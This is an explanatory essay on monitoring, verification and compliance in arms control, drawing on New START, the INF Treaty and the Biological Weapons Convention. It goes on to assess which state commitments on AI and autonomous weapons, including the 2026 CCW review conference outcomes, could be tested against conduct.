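# Verifying Compliance with Arms Control Commitments on AI

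## Monitoring, verification and compliance in arms control

Arms control is the practice of limiting, reducing or banning weapons by agreement between states. These agreements affect the parties' security, and a party may gain by cheating, so states rarely rely on promises alone. Since the late 1950s, many treaties have included ways to check compliance, which over time came to include satellites, data exchanges and inspection teams. More recently, states and companies have begun to make commitments about artificial intelligence (AI), covering weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention, human control over attacks, and the development of powerful AI models. Many of the ideas and terms used in checking these commitments come from the older treaties.

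### The terms

Compliance means doing what an agreement requires. A state that has agreed to deploy no more than 1,550 nuclear warheads complies if it deploys 1,550 or fewer, whether or not anyone outside can tell. Monitoring is the collection of information that bears on the obligation, such as satellite photographs of missile bases or the serial numbers that an inspector reads off a missile. Verification is the judgement, based on that information, of whether the party is complying. The former US arms control official Edward Ifft makes this distinction between monitoring and verification in *Witness for the Prosecution* and says that the judgement is made "at the political level", that is, by governments rather than by the technicians and analysts who do the monitoring.

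Usage is looser than that. Ifft concedes that people often say "verification" for both activities, and United Nations documents tend to do the same. In the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Verification in all its aspects* (2008), a panel of government experts described verification as collecting, collating and analysing information to reach a judgement on compliance. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook by the UN research institute UNIDIR and the London research centre VERTIC, gives nearly the same definition and treats monitoring as one part of verification. Caughley's *Nuclear Disarmament Verification* divides verification into monitoring, analysing the evidence, and determining whether a breach has occurred. Usage varies even in Washington, where Woolf's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), a report for the US Congress, applies "verification" to the whole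 process and calls the final judgement "evaluation".

The loose use of "verification" does little harm until someone describes a commitment as "subject to verification". This may mean that someone is gathering information, or that someone can reach a conclusion from it. The narrow sense distinguishes the two, while the broad sense obscures cases where there is plenty of information but no way to conclude anything from it.

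Computer scientists use "verification" in another sense. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification, for instance that a sorting routine puts any list in the right order. If the proof is sound, the result holds without exception for that code and that specification. Verification in arms control uses incomplete evidence to judge the conduct of a party that may be lying. A state could hold a sound proof about one targeting program and install a different program in its drones, which would breach its commitments even though the proof was still valid.

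### From declaration to response: New START

The New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, or New START, shows how monitoring, verification and compliance work together. The United States and Russia signed it in 2010, and it was in force from February 2011 to February 2026. According to TASS's *FACTBOX* (2026), it limited each side to 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers in all, deployed or not.

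Each government began by giving the other a database listing the numbers, types and locations of its missiles, launchers and bombers, a serial number for each missile and bomber, and the number of warheads on each deployed missile. Caughley calls this kind of opening statement a baseline declaration because later changes can be measured against it. The two sides then kept the database current by notifying each other of changes. Russia, for example, had to give at least 48 hours' notice before a new missile left the factory.

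The parties then collected data, mostly through intelligence agencies using what treaties call national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, radars and electronic listening systems for monitoring the other party from outside its territory. Both sides agreed not to interfere with these systems or conceal weapons in ways that would impede verification. The rest of the data came from on-site inspections, in which a team from one party (or from an international body) enters the other's territory to examine a facility. New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year at short notice, ten at operational bases and eight at places such as storage depots, repair plants and test ranges. At a missile base, the inspectors could pick one missile and count its warheads. The hosts could cover each warhead separately to hide its design while still allowing the count.

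Some of the data that the two sides exchanged under New START had little to do with the treaty's limits. Under the first START treaty, signed in 1991, each side had broadcast measurements from its missile flight tests, known as telemetry, which helped the other side check a cap on the weight the missiles could carry. New START had no such cap, but the parties still agreed to exchange telemetry from up to five launches a year for the sake of openness. The US defense secretary, Robert Gates, said that his country did not need the data to verify Russian compliance. Woolf notes more generally that information can have great value for intelligence but little for verification.

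Each side also relied on its own specialists for analysis. They sorted the images and signals, compared sources and tried to resolve discrepancies, but could not resolve them all. The files that reach political leaders will usually contain some doubt.

Governments, rather than inspectors, judge compliance. According to Ifft, inspectors may report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation", partly to keep relations in the field civil and partly because a sound judgement may need information that inspectors have not seen. Woolf calls this stage essentially political. A dispute over New START's limits is an example. By 2018, the United States and Russia had both said that they had met the limits. Russia's Foreign Ministry objected, according to *The New START Treaty* (2026) by the state-owned outlet Sputnik International, that the United States had done so by excluding 56 submarine missile launchers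 and 41 B-52H bombers that it classed as converted to other uses. Both sides knew that the launchers and bombers existed, but they disagreed about whether the conversion had removed them from the count.

If a government concludes that there is a compliance problem, it has to choose a response. Under New START, the two sides could raise doubts privately in the Bilateral Consultative Commission. They could also use ordinary diplomacy, change their own forces to offset the other side's gain or, at the extreme, withdraw from the treaty.

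The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 required large early-warning radars to be on the edge of a country's territory and face outward, since a radar placed inland might help to guide a nationwide missile defence. In the early 1980s the United States detected a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that met neither condition. The Soviet Union replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed, and offered its own reading of "periphery". The United States took the matter to the treaty's commission in 1983 and published its finding the next year. The Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation and returned to compliance. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, doubt that the radar had much military significance. They also note that the public accusation came shortly after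 the Reagan administration had announced a missile defence programme that was itself incompatible with the treaty. From this and two other cases, they conclude that the outcome of such disputes often depends more on politics than on technical evidence.

### Who does the work when there are many parties

The US-Russian treaties had no independent body to gather data or settle disputes, so each state judged the other's compliance. Treaties with many members usually rely on an international inspectorate to collect the data and do much of the analysis. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear material, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects chemical plants and the destruction of old weapons stocks. A council or board of member states then considers the findings and can refer a serious case to the UN Security Council.

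Experts disagree about how far an inspectorate's view amounts to a verdict on compliance. The panel in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs volume accepted that international bodies may have a mandate to verify, but left states ultimately responsible for assessing compliance. This is realistic for a country with its own satellites, but Ifft asks how Bolivia could form an independent opinion on technical activities in Iran, and observes that many smaller states in practice adopt the inspectorate's conclusion. A finding of non-compliance also does not guarantee a response. The IAEA's board reported North Korea's non-compliance to the Security Council in 2003, and the Council had taken no action at the time Ifft wrote.

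### Correct and complete

Inspectors must check whether a declaration is accurate and whether it is complete. Specialists in nuclear safeguards call these correctness and completeness. Caughley, following the Australian safeguards official John Carlson, describes the same division in inspection systems like the one for chemical weapons, which have routine measures to confirm what the parties declare and separate procedures for suspected undeclared items.

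Inspectors can check the correctness of a declaration by sampling. Suppose that a tenth of one side's missiles carried more warheads than the database showed, and that inspectors chose ten missiles at random over a year. The chance that all ten would match their entries is 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 35 per cent, so inspectors would have roughly a 65 per cent chance of discovering the cheating each year. If only one missile in a hundred carried extra warheads, that chance would fall to about 10 per cent. These proportions are invented, but they show why ten visits a year could deter a large scheme and would probably miss a very small one. The visits could not establish the total number of warheads, and the negotiators did not intend them to.

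Completeness is harder to verify, because inspectors are looking for things that nobody has listed. Under the 1991 START treaty, American inspectors kept a permanent watch at the gate of the Russian missile plant at Votkinsk, using scales and measuring devices to make their own count of the mobile missiles that came out. The treaty also used serial numbers, so inspectors might detect a hidden missile if it turned up at a declared base. New START extended the serial numbers to all the missiles and bombers under its limits but ended the watch at the factory gate. Critics complained that the United States had lost its independent count of new missiles. American officials replied, in Woolf's summary, that they had 15 years of records and that Russia was now adding six or seven missiles a year, whereas the Soviet Union had built dozens. That answer was reasonable in 2011, but it also shows that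 confidence in completeness may depend partly on circumstances that no treaty controls.

Some treaties also allow challenge inspections, in which one party can demand a visit to any site, declared or not, in another party's territory to settle a suspicion. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the suspected state has no right to refuse. The UN panel was cautious about what these inspections achieve, because states must be willing to request them, and inspectors must find the right place and reach it before the evidence is gone. Challenge inspections are routine under some agreements and hardly ever happen under others.

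One undeclared missile is enough to show that a declaration is incomplete, but even after a long run of clean inspections, the inspectors may have gone to the wrong places. Ifft therefore advises international bodies to be careful about certifying that a state is in compliance, even where they would know enough to declare a breach. He adds that if they took this caution to extremes, they would never close any compliance question.

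### The sixteen principles

In 1988 the UN Disarmament Commission, which includes every member state, agreed on sixteen principles of verification, and the General Assembly endorsed them. Several restate practices that the nuclear treaties had already adopted. Verification needs a mixture of techniques, including national technical means and on-site inspection (principle 4). Parties should promise not to interfere with those techniques or deliberately conceal things (6 and 7), and should regard a request for an inspection as normal (14). The test of a regime is whether it can provide, in good time, "clear and convincing evidence of compliance or non-compliance" (11). It must also cover all relevant weapons, facilities, locations and activities (16).

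UNIDIR and VERTIC observe that nobody could fully apply all sixteen principles, because some contradict each other. They do not say which, but the fifteenth and sixteenth are obvious candidates. Inspectors who may go to every relevant location will find it hard to avoid "unduly interfering with the internal affairs" of the state they visit, as the fifteenth requires. Negotiators have to decide how much certainty to give up for privacy, and their choices have varied between treaties.

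### What comes first

Much of the monitoring and verification under New START stopped in the treaty's last years. Russia closed its sites to American inspectors in August 2022. According to TASS, its Foreign Ministry blamed Western sanctions, which it said kept Russian inspectors from reaching the United States. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty. The data exchanges also stopped, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), although both governments said they were still observing the numerical limits. They may have been, but each had lost much of the evidence it needed to judge the other's compliance.

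The limits lapsed on 5 February 2026. The next day, the Kremlin said both sides saw a need for early talks, while Washington insisted that any new treaty include China, according to KSAT's *Russia and US discussed nuclear arms and agreed talks need to start* (2026). Six months later there was still no dialogue, according to *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) in the Moscow daily Коммерсантъ. Both countries would operate their satellites with or without a treaty, so each can still count the other's missile silos, but there is no longer a limit to compare the count with.

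Monitoring comes early in the sequence from declaration to response, and verification draws on the evidence it gathers. Yet under the ninth UN principle, negotiators should address verification at the outset, before there is any agreement to monitor. The UN panel's first recommendation was that states should, where appropriate, define their commitments in a way that permits effective verification. This raises the question of in what sense verification could be a precondition of monitoring, if the judgement can only follow the evidence.

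## Why monitoring compliance requires a rule that can be verified

A commitment must be verifiable before anyone can monitor compliance with it, meaning that people could obtain evidence to distinguish compliance from breach. Similarly, a doctor can order a blood test without yet having a diagnosis, but someone must already know which substance to measure and what level of it suggests illness.

### The argument

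Monitoring compliance means collecting evidence about whether a party is following a rule. Satellite photographs of a harbour, for example, become evidence about compliance only when someone compares them with an obligation, such as a limit on submarines.

An inspector's observation is evidence about compliance only if it is more or less likely when the party is breaking the rule than when the party is following it. For example, an analyst can't learn anything about illegal production from lights burning all night at a missile plant if the plant would keep them on whether or not it was producing missiles illegally.

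Monitoring compliance requires a verifiable rule. For an observation to be more likely when a party is cheating than when it is complying, or vice versa, three conditions must hold. The rule must determine whether a given piece of conduct is allowed. Permitted and forbidden conduct must differ in some feature or event that an outside party can detect. The monitor must also have access to it. If any of these conditions is missing, the evidence will look much the same whether or not the party is cheating, and collecting more of it will not help.

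Paula DeSutter, who headed the US State Department's verification bureau from 2002 to 2009, gives examples of rules that are hard to verify in *The Foreign Service Journal* (2009). The proposed Fissile Material Cutoff Treaty would ban the production of nuclear explosive material for weapons after a set date. The rule is clear enough on paper, but inspectors who found a cask of the material would need to know when its owner had produced it and for what purpose. DeSutter says that the best technology might reveal the date of last processing but not always the date of production. Similarly, biological inspectors might confirm that a plant was making botulism toxin without learning whether it was for weapons or medicine. Inspectors may also lack access. North Korea let American and international inspectors into only three of the many buildings at its Yongbyon nuclear site.

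Monitoring compliance requires collecting evidence that can distinguish compliance from breach, though the evidence need not be conclusive and nobody needs to have reached a verdict in advance. To some extent this follows from what "monitoring compliance" means. But governments can make the practical mistake of installing sensors, exchanging data and holding inspections for years when none of it could reveal a breach. DeSutter calls this "feel-good verification" and thinks it can be worse than nothing, because observers who believe that inspectors have a threat under control may stop looking for other ways to deal with it, and a state that knows the inspections cannot catch it has an incentive to cheat.

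### A useful test and a useless one

Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival is breaking a rule, and it can choose between two tests. The better test detects 90 per cent of breaches and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of cases of compliance. For the weaker test, the figures are 12 and 10 per cent. The table shows the results expected from each test in 1,000 such cases, of which 100 are breaches.

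| | Better test | Weaker test |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms among the 100 breaches | 90 | 12 |
| Alarms among the 900 cases of compliance | 45 | 90 |
| Chance of breach after an alarm | 90 in 135, about 67% | 12 in 102, about 11.8% |
| Chance of breach after a clean result | 10 in 865, about 1.2% | 88 in 898, about 9.8% |

Bayes's rule gives the chance of a breach after an alarm as dp / (dp + f(1 − p)), where p is the chance of a breach before the test, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate. *Bayesian Analysis of Target Detection with Enhanced Receiver Operating Characteristic* (2019) uses the same formula to judge whether a radar signal comes from a real target.

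A third of the better test's alarms are false, so an alarm gives the government good reason to investigate further but does not prove a breach. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list possible responses to an ambiguous finding, from requesting clarification and conducting a focused investigation of the suspect facility to emergency shutdowns and partial penalties. If a second, independent run of the better test also raised an alarm, the chance of a breach would rise from 67 to about 97 per cent.

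Whatever the result of the weaker test, a government that saw a 10 per cent chance of a violation beforehand should still see a chance of roughly 10 per cent afterwards. If the test's errors were independent, repeating it around 1,500 times would distinguish a 12 per cent alarm rate from a 10 per cent one fairly reliably. In practice, errors tend to recur for the same reason. A sensor that mistakes a fuel lorry for a missile launcher once will probably do so again.

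The 10 per cent starting figure is the weak point of the example. The radar paper notes that the need to assume such a figure has long been controversial, and the result depends heavily on it. After one alarm from the better test, a government that had put the chance of breach at 1 per cent should raise it to about 15 per cent, while one that had started at 50 per cent should raise it to 95. *Constrained Bayesian Networks* (2017) models an arms inspection around the question "Is the Host cheating?" Experiments supply the figures for the instruments, but the inspecting country has to supply its own beliefs about how the host might cheat. Rival governments may never agree on such beliefs. They are more likely to agree on detection and false alarm rates, which their technicians can measure together, and whether a rule can be verified depends on those rates.

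### Proving a breach and proving compliance

If a test detected only 12 per cent of breaches but never raised a false alarm, a single alarm would prove a breach. A clean result would lower the estimated probability of a breach only slightly, for example from 10 per cent to 8.9 per cent. Searches for banned objects are often like this. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026), which models inspections for nuclear warheads in orbit, assumes for simplicity that inspectors never mistake anything else for a warhead. On that assumption, finding one warhead proves a breach, however many other satellites carry none.

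Compliance with a ban is much harder to prove than a violation, because it is a negative claim about every place and time. A state that says it has no banned missiles is saying that there are none in any building, tunnel or forest, and have been none since the ban took effect. Suppose a cheating state would hide its missiles at one of 1,000 possible sites, and inspectors visit 100 of them at random. The inspectors would have a 90 per cent chance of missing the missiles, so if they find nothing, a 10 per cent suspicion of cheating should fall only to about 9.1 per cent. If the hiding place is not on their list, the visits should not lower the suspicion.

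Some bans largely avoid this difficulty. A ban on nuclear test explosions covers the whole planet, but a large explosion sends waves through the ground, the sea or the air. Ola Dahlman, a specialist in test-ban monitoring, writes in UNIDIR's *Arms control verification* (2010) that the network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty consists of 321 stations in more than 90 countries. If those stations detect nothing, that is real evidence of compliance, at least for explosions big enough to register. Detecting nothing is weaker evidence when breaches are small, quiet and indoors, as a forbidden change to software would be.

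A violator, however, has to escape every inspection. If each year's visits had a 10 per cent chance of finding the hidden missiles, the chance of discovery would pass one half in the seventh year. The paper on the Outer Space Treaty argues more generally that inspections matter for the risk they create for a potential violator as well as the assurance they give everyone else. Even a poor search may therefore deter violations if it has some chance of finding them.

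Negotiators can sometimes make compliance easier to prove by replacing a ban with a positive duty. If a rule says that no weapon may attack without a human order, a state would have to prove that no such attack ever happened. The rule could instead say that a person must order each attack. This is logically the same requirement, but the state could now prove compliance by producing a record for each attack of who gave the order and when. A missing record would count against the state. Pharmacists have a similar duty to keep a prescription for every sale of morphine.

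Baker and colleagues apply the distinction to computing. If a rule requires an AI company to run the model it claims to be running and not a cheaper one, a verifier need only check that the company's account of its work is correct. For a general ban on some kind of AI development or use, the verifier must also look for undeclared data centres and computing.

A positive duty solves only part of the problem, because an attacker could leave an attack out of its own list. Verifiers therefore need a list from another source, and in war the people under attack can often supply at least some of it. Any scheme for recording human control would also have to show that nobody wrote the record after the attack.

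### Cheating unseen

Governments may also refuse a rule they cannot verify. Baker and colleagues argue that states may be unwilling to limit their advanced AI if they cannot trust others to do the same, because one-sided restraint could put them at a strategic disadvantage. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly argues for letting governments check compliance instead of relying on goodwill.

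Whether a state accepts an agreement can depend on the quality of the evidence about compliance, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a state gains 5 points from an agreement if its rival complies, loses 10 if the rival secretly cheats, and gets nothing if it stays out. Joining is then worthwhile only if the chance of secret cheating is below one in three, so a state that puts the chance at 50 per cent will stay out. If it expects to have the better of the two tests above, it knows that a clean result would lower its estimate to 9.5 per cent, low enough for it to remain in the agreement. A clean result from the weaker test would lower the estimate only to 49.4 per cent, and the state would still want to leave.

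Weak verification may also make cheating more likely. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, argues that under weak verification parties have less to fear from cheating, are more tempted to cheat before others do, and are less likely to be stopped if they try. He assumes that experts recognise the system as weak, and that the parties are in something like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by cheating whatever the other does, or at least that they have little trust in each other.

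States sometimes sign arms control agreements they cannot check. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight, not even a procedure for raising concerns. Their classification may be rough, because they did the research around a two-day event, but the number of agreements without oversight is large enough that this does not change the conclusion.

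A state gives up little by signing if it does not want the weapon anyway. It may also feel safe without its rival's restraint. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concedes that cooperation might be unnecessary if the United States could keep its lead through export controls on chips and strong security around its models. The political argument seems sound where a government values what it would give up and fears that a rival could gain from secret cheating. Those conditions probably apply more to the most powerful AI models than to most of the weapons in older treaties.

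### The SS-23 missiles

A dispute over Soviet missiles at the end of the Cold War shows what happens when a rule does not make clear which cases violate it. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate their missiles with ranges of roughly 300 to 3,400 miles, including the Soviet SS-23. According to *The SS-23 Issue*, by the American congressman Henry Hyde (1990), the Soviet Union declared in October 1989 that it had destroyed its SS-23s. In March 1990, East Germany announced that it was destroying some SS-23s of its own.

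The United States had not known that East Germany had any SS-23 missiles. The Soviet Union had transferred 24 each to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria about two years before it signed the INF Treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997).

Once the missiles had come to light, the two governments disagreed about whether the Soviet Union still possessed them. They did not need better monitoring to establish that the missiles existed. The treaty covered only American and Soviet weapons, and the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that there might be no violation if the Soviet Union had transferred ownership before the treaty took effect. Moscow said that it had sold or given the missiles away before signing, and so did not have to destroy or even report them. Washington considered this probably accurate but unsatisfactory, according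 to a later report in the Los Angeles Times. American officials also recalled that in 1987 Moscow had insisted that West Germany's American-made Pershing 1 missiles be eliminated.

In February 1991 the US administration told Congress that the Soviet Union had negotiated in bad faith. DeSutter points out that this finding did not settle who possessed the missiles. American officials obtained documents about the transfers and found that every missile had a connecting section that would let it carry a nuclear warhead, but that the Soviet Union had supplied conventional warheads for only half of them. None of the three countries that received the missiles had nuclear weapons, so one could infer that the Soviet Union had kept some role in arming the other half. In September 1991 the United States concluded that the Soviet Union had "probably violated" the treaty.

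DeSutter concludes that even very intrusive verification does little good if policymakers cannot decide whether an activity is allowed. The case supports her, though it also shows that clarity is a matter of degree. A working SS-23 in a Soviet depot after the deadline would have been a breach on any reading. Even in the disputed cases, the connecting sections had some bearing on possession, and because of them the American finding changed from bad faith to a probable violation. A rule can be vague in some cases and still be verifiable in most, but a party looking for an advantage will act where the rule is vague. If the treaty had required each side to declare every SS-23 it had ever built and where it was, a count would have been enough.

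### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, is harder to reconcile with the argument because it bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons but has no standing verification regime. A state that suspects another of a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, and the parties have promised to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts.

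This was a deliberate choice. The security scholar Jez Littlewood, also in UNIDIR's collection, writes that the United States and the Soviet Union did not think verification necessary and presented other countries with identical drafts to accept or reject. The US Senate ratified the convention although, according to DeSutter, officials had judged throughout the negotiations that it would be hard to verify. Talks on a legally binding protocol with verification measures began in 1995 and collapsed in 2001, when the United States withdrew its support.

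Richard Guthrie partly disagrees with the many people who call the convention weak for these reasons. In CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), he writes that biological weapons have not become widespread in the way many commentators feared, and he gives the convention much of the credit. If he is right, an unverified ban can do a great deal of good.

He may well be right. A ban can strengthen a taboo, shape national laws and give officials a reason to reject a weapon that their generals did not much want. But if the argument about evidence is right, outsiders will still find it hard to tell who is complying, and the record is consistent with this. The Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after the convention took effect, which Russia acknowledged only in 1992. Littlewood lists further problems over the convention's first 35 years, including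 alleged use and suspected development, production and stockpiling. Without verification, Guthrie's claim of success is also hard to test, because a hidden programme would not show up in the count.

The convention's members are still pursuing verification. In 2022 they set up a working group whose agenda includes compliance and verification. By the end of August 2026, according to CBW Events, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the text of the group's draft report, but they still disagreed about whether new verification arrangements could be legally binding. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) notes that only five days of negotiation remain, scheduled for December in Geneva.

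The convention therefore weakens the political argument more than the argument about evidence. Two rival powers accepted a ban that neither could verify, and one of them cheated on a large scale. Wan and colleagues fear the same pattern for military AI, with states signing treaties and filing voluntary reports but nobody checking them.

### Information without a compliance test

Confidence-building measures raise a different objection, since they involve plenty of monitoring but no test of compliance. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in 1986 and 1991 to exchange information annually to address concerns about one another's conduct. The exchange of missile telemetry under New START had a similar purpose. If such exchanges are useful, governments seem able to benefit from monitoring without a verifiable rule.

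A list of a country's high-security laboratories may prevent a misunderstanding, put scientists in touch with one another or give analysts a baseline for later comparison, but none of these is monitoring compliance. The list is relatively weak evidence about a secret weapons programme, because a country with such a programme could report its legitimate laboratories as fully as an innocent country would and leave the others out. The list might still help if other states had independent information to compare it with.

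The exchanges do involve one verifiable rule, the duty to take part, because anyone with the list of members can see who has sent in a report. Littlewood writes that most parties fail to supply compliance information under the existing arrangements. He suggests that the convention's members should think less about verification and more about how each state can demonstrate its own compliance. This would turn part of the ban into a positive duty, although demonstrating good conduct at one laboratory would not prove good conduct at another.

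### Starting with an incomplete system

Baker recommends that governments build an initial, incomplete verification system for AI rather than wait until verification is ready. The system should come with legal powers and precedents that would let states close its gaps quickly once they had the political will. His evidence is that all the strongest systems in nuclear arms control followed weaker ones. International nuclear safeguards began with research reactors and expanded to all of a state's nuclear facilities. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range missiles, where the stakes were higher.

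Preparations for the test ban started earlier still, in 1976, when the main disarmament negotiating body in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to develop and test a worldwide seismic monitoring system. The group had only two chairmen in twenty years, and its mandate did not need yearly renewal. Its members ran several trials, set up many monitoring stations and built a prototype data centre. Diplomats did not finish the treaty until 1996, and by then much of this was ready for use. Dahlman's favourable view of the group is unsurprising, since he chaired it from 1982, but the network it designed is operating even though the treaty has never entered into force.

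These cases show that monitoring can begin before a treaty is finished. The scientists did, however, know roughly what the rule would be. A test ban would forbid nuclear explosions, and they had to find out how well instruments could detect one. They were working on the observable and on access to it, two of the things that make a rule verifiable. The early nuclear safeguards were incomplete in another way. Inspectors had the means to answer a narrow question, whether a state had diverted material from its declared facilities, but they had little chance of finding undeclared facilities.

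Baker reports that the early nuclear safeguards repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities and that Iraq came close to developing nuclear weapons despite inspections. The shock persuaded governments to strengthen the system greatly, so starting early arguably worked in the end, but it could easily have ended worse. Looking only at strong systems that began weak also creates a selection problem, since some weak systems stay weak. The data exchanges under the Biological Weapons Convention, for example, are forty years old and have not developed into verification.

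Starting early is most likely to help when the first step is small but can already be verified. Baker suggests such a step for AI in his proposals for tracking advanced chips. Inspectors would check whether a declared set of chips is where its owner says it is, and they could begin before governments had agreed on what anyone may use the chips for.

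## Which AI commitments by states can be tested against conduct

Whether a commitment can be tested depends on whom it binds, what it requires or forbids, what evidence would distinguish compliance from breach, and who may collect that evidence. States have made at least six relevant commitments about AI since 2023. Commitments to hold meetings and write texts are the easiest to test. Commitments about weapons and their use are harder to test, usually because the wording is too loose or only the state itself holds the evidence.

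### The mandate to write an instrument

Most of the diplomacy on autonomous weapons takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties whose protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. They hold a review conference every five years, and the seventh ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026.

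Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a legally binding instrument, according to Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. As a compromise, the parties gave a group of governmental experts 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument, and left its legal nature open. The experts are to recommend in 2028 whether it should become a binding protocol, according to the Turkish broadcaster A News. The parties settled on the word "develop" after some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

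The mandate is easy to test because it will be clear by the end of 2028 whether the group has met, produced a text and made its recommendation. But the mandate places no duty on any army, so nothing a state does with a weapon could breach it.

The conference was also supposed to review how states were carrying out the convention and its existing protocols, but A News reports that procedural disagreements prevented this. According to The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), Russian objections over procedure had forced the cancellation of several formal meetings earlier in the week. States lost one of their few regular chances to discuss compliance with rules they had already accepted.

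A month earlier, the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament, had approved a resolution calling on states to negotiate an instrument. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, said 163 states supported the call, in a statement quoted by A News. At the review conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted just over 95 states in favour of a treaty. The second count is lower partly because the CCW has 128 parties, while the General Assembly has 193 members. A government can also support "an instrument" without wanting a treaty.

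Resolutions of this kind are legally non-binding recommendations. Votes and speeches are public, so outsiders can compare what a government supported in New York with what it argued in Geneva, but only partly, because the conference kept campaigners and observers out of many discussions, as Stop Killer Robots complained. A government could have voted for talks in October and resisted them in a closed session in November.

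### What the experts agreed in September

The group of experts that will draft the instrument adopted a report containing "elements of an instrument" by consensus on 4 September 2026. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the report to a preparatory meeting the following week, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. He said the elements included a description of the weapons, prohibitions and regulations based on international humanitarian law (the law governing conduct in war), a requirement of control and human judgment, and measures on risk reduction, responsibility and accountability.

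The elements almost certainly contain no verification provision in the arms control sense. The draft of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), had no declarations, no inspections and no body to hear complaints, and left states to check themselves. They were to conduct legal reviews of whether their own new weapons would be lawful, and the draft encouraged them to share their review practices. They also had to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents that might break the law.

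The chair did not mention verification when he presented the adopted text. France's delegate listed "verification measures" among its contents, but the phrase comes from a machine transcript of an interpreter's English, and the delegate may have meant the legal reviews. The negotiations had been moving away from outside scrutiny. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the session on 3 September, the chair explains that he had shortened one paragraph on states' obligations because he wanted to avoid interfering in states' internal matters.

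Several other changes made the elements harder to test. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and other states weakened provisions that had wide support. The final version no longer refers to design and development, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Traceability matters most for testing, because reconstructing an attack may require a record of what the weapon did.

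The chair had also removed a paragraph on manufacturing. Under the December draft, states were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that they could not use lawfully, apart from a minimum number for training and developing countermeasures. Some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and the chair thought that "should" might weaken obligations that states already had. The paragraph would have been hard to apply, although it covered the factories, stockpiles and shipments that arms inspectors have traditionally checked. Whether a state could use a drone lawfully depends on where and how it uses the drone, and an inspector could not determine that by examining the drone in a warehouse.

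France also regretted that the elements did not cover legal reviews of modified weapons or limits on a system changing its own mission parameters. The December draft had covered both. The United States agreed that the experts needed more time to settle when and how states should review modifications. Omitting these reviews leaves a large gap for weapons that depend on software, because a state could review one version and use another in battle.

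### Binding rules or existing law

The states and campaigners that want a treaty argue that existing law leaves too much room for interpretation. Austria told the preparatory meeting that states needed legal clarity to avoid many different national approaches. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups add that armies are already testing and deploying autonomous weapons, and that some states have used the consensus rule to block progress for years. The ICRC wants a binding instrument that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people directly, and restricts the rest.

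The United States and Russia reply that humanitarian law already covers these weapons, because it requires commanders to distinguish fighters from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions, whatever weapon they use. The United States also argues, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), that no single standard of control suits every system and mission, and that fixed standards would hamper forces whose enemies ignored them. Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for extra restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. These are reasonable objections to some of the proposed rules. A missile defence system, for example, needs a different kind of supervision from an armed drone over a city.

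Neither camp has said much about verification. The United States proposed voluntary exchanges on how states apply humanitarian law to these weapons, which it called a confidence-building and transparency measure. India wanted a forum for governments to discuss how they were implementing the agreed elements. Türkiye, which opposes a binding instrument, said the report should not be read as requiring states to share source code or training data, according to a United Nations transcript of 4 September. Russia wants each state to choose its own forms and methods of human control, which would leave other states with no common standard to check against.

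In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the experts, Human Rights Watch asked them to keep provisions on traceability and accountability, extend the prohibitions to weapons that target people, and refer to human rights law in the text. It did not ask for inspections. The organization may regard verification as a matter for the negotiations, although the UN's principles advise states to address it from the start.

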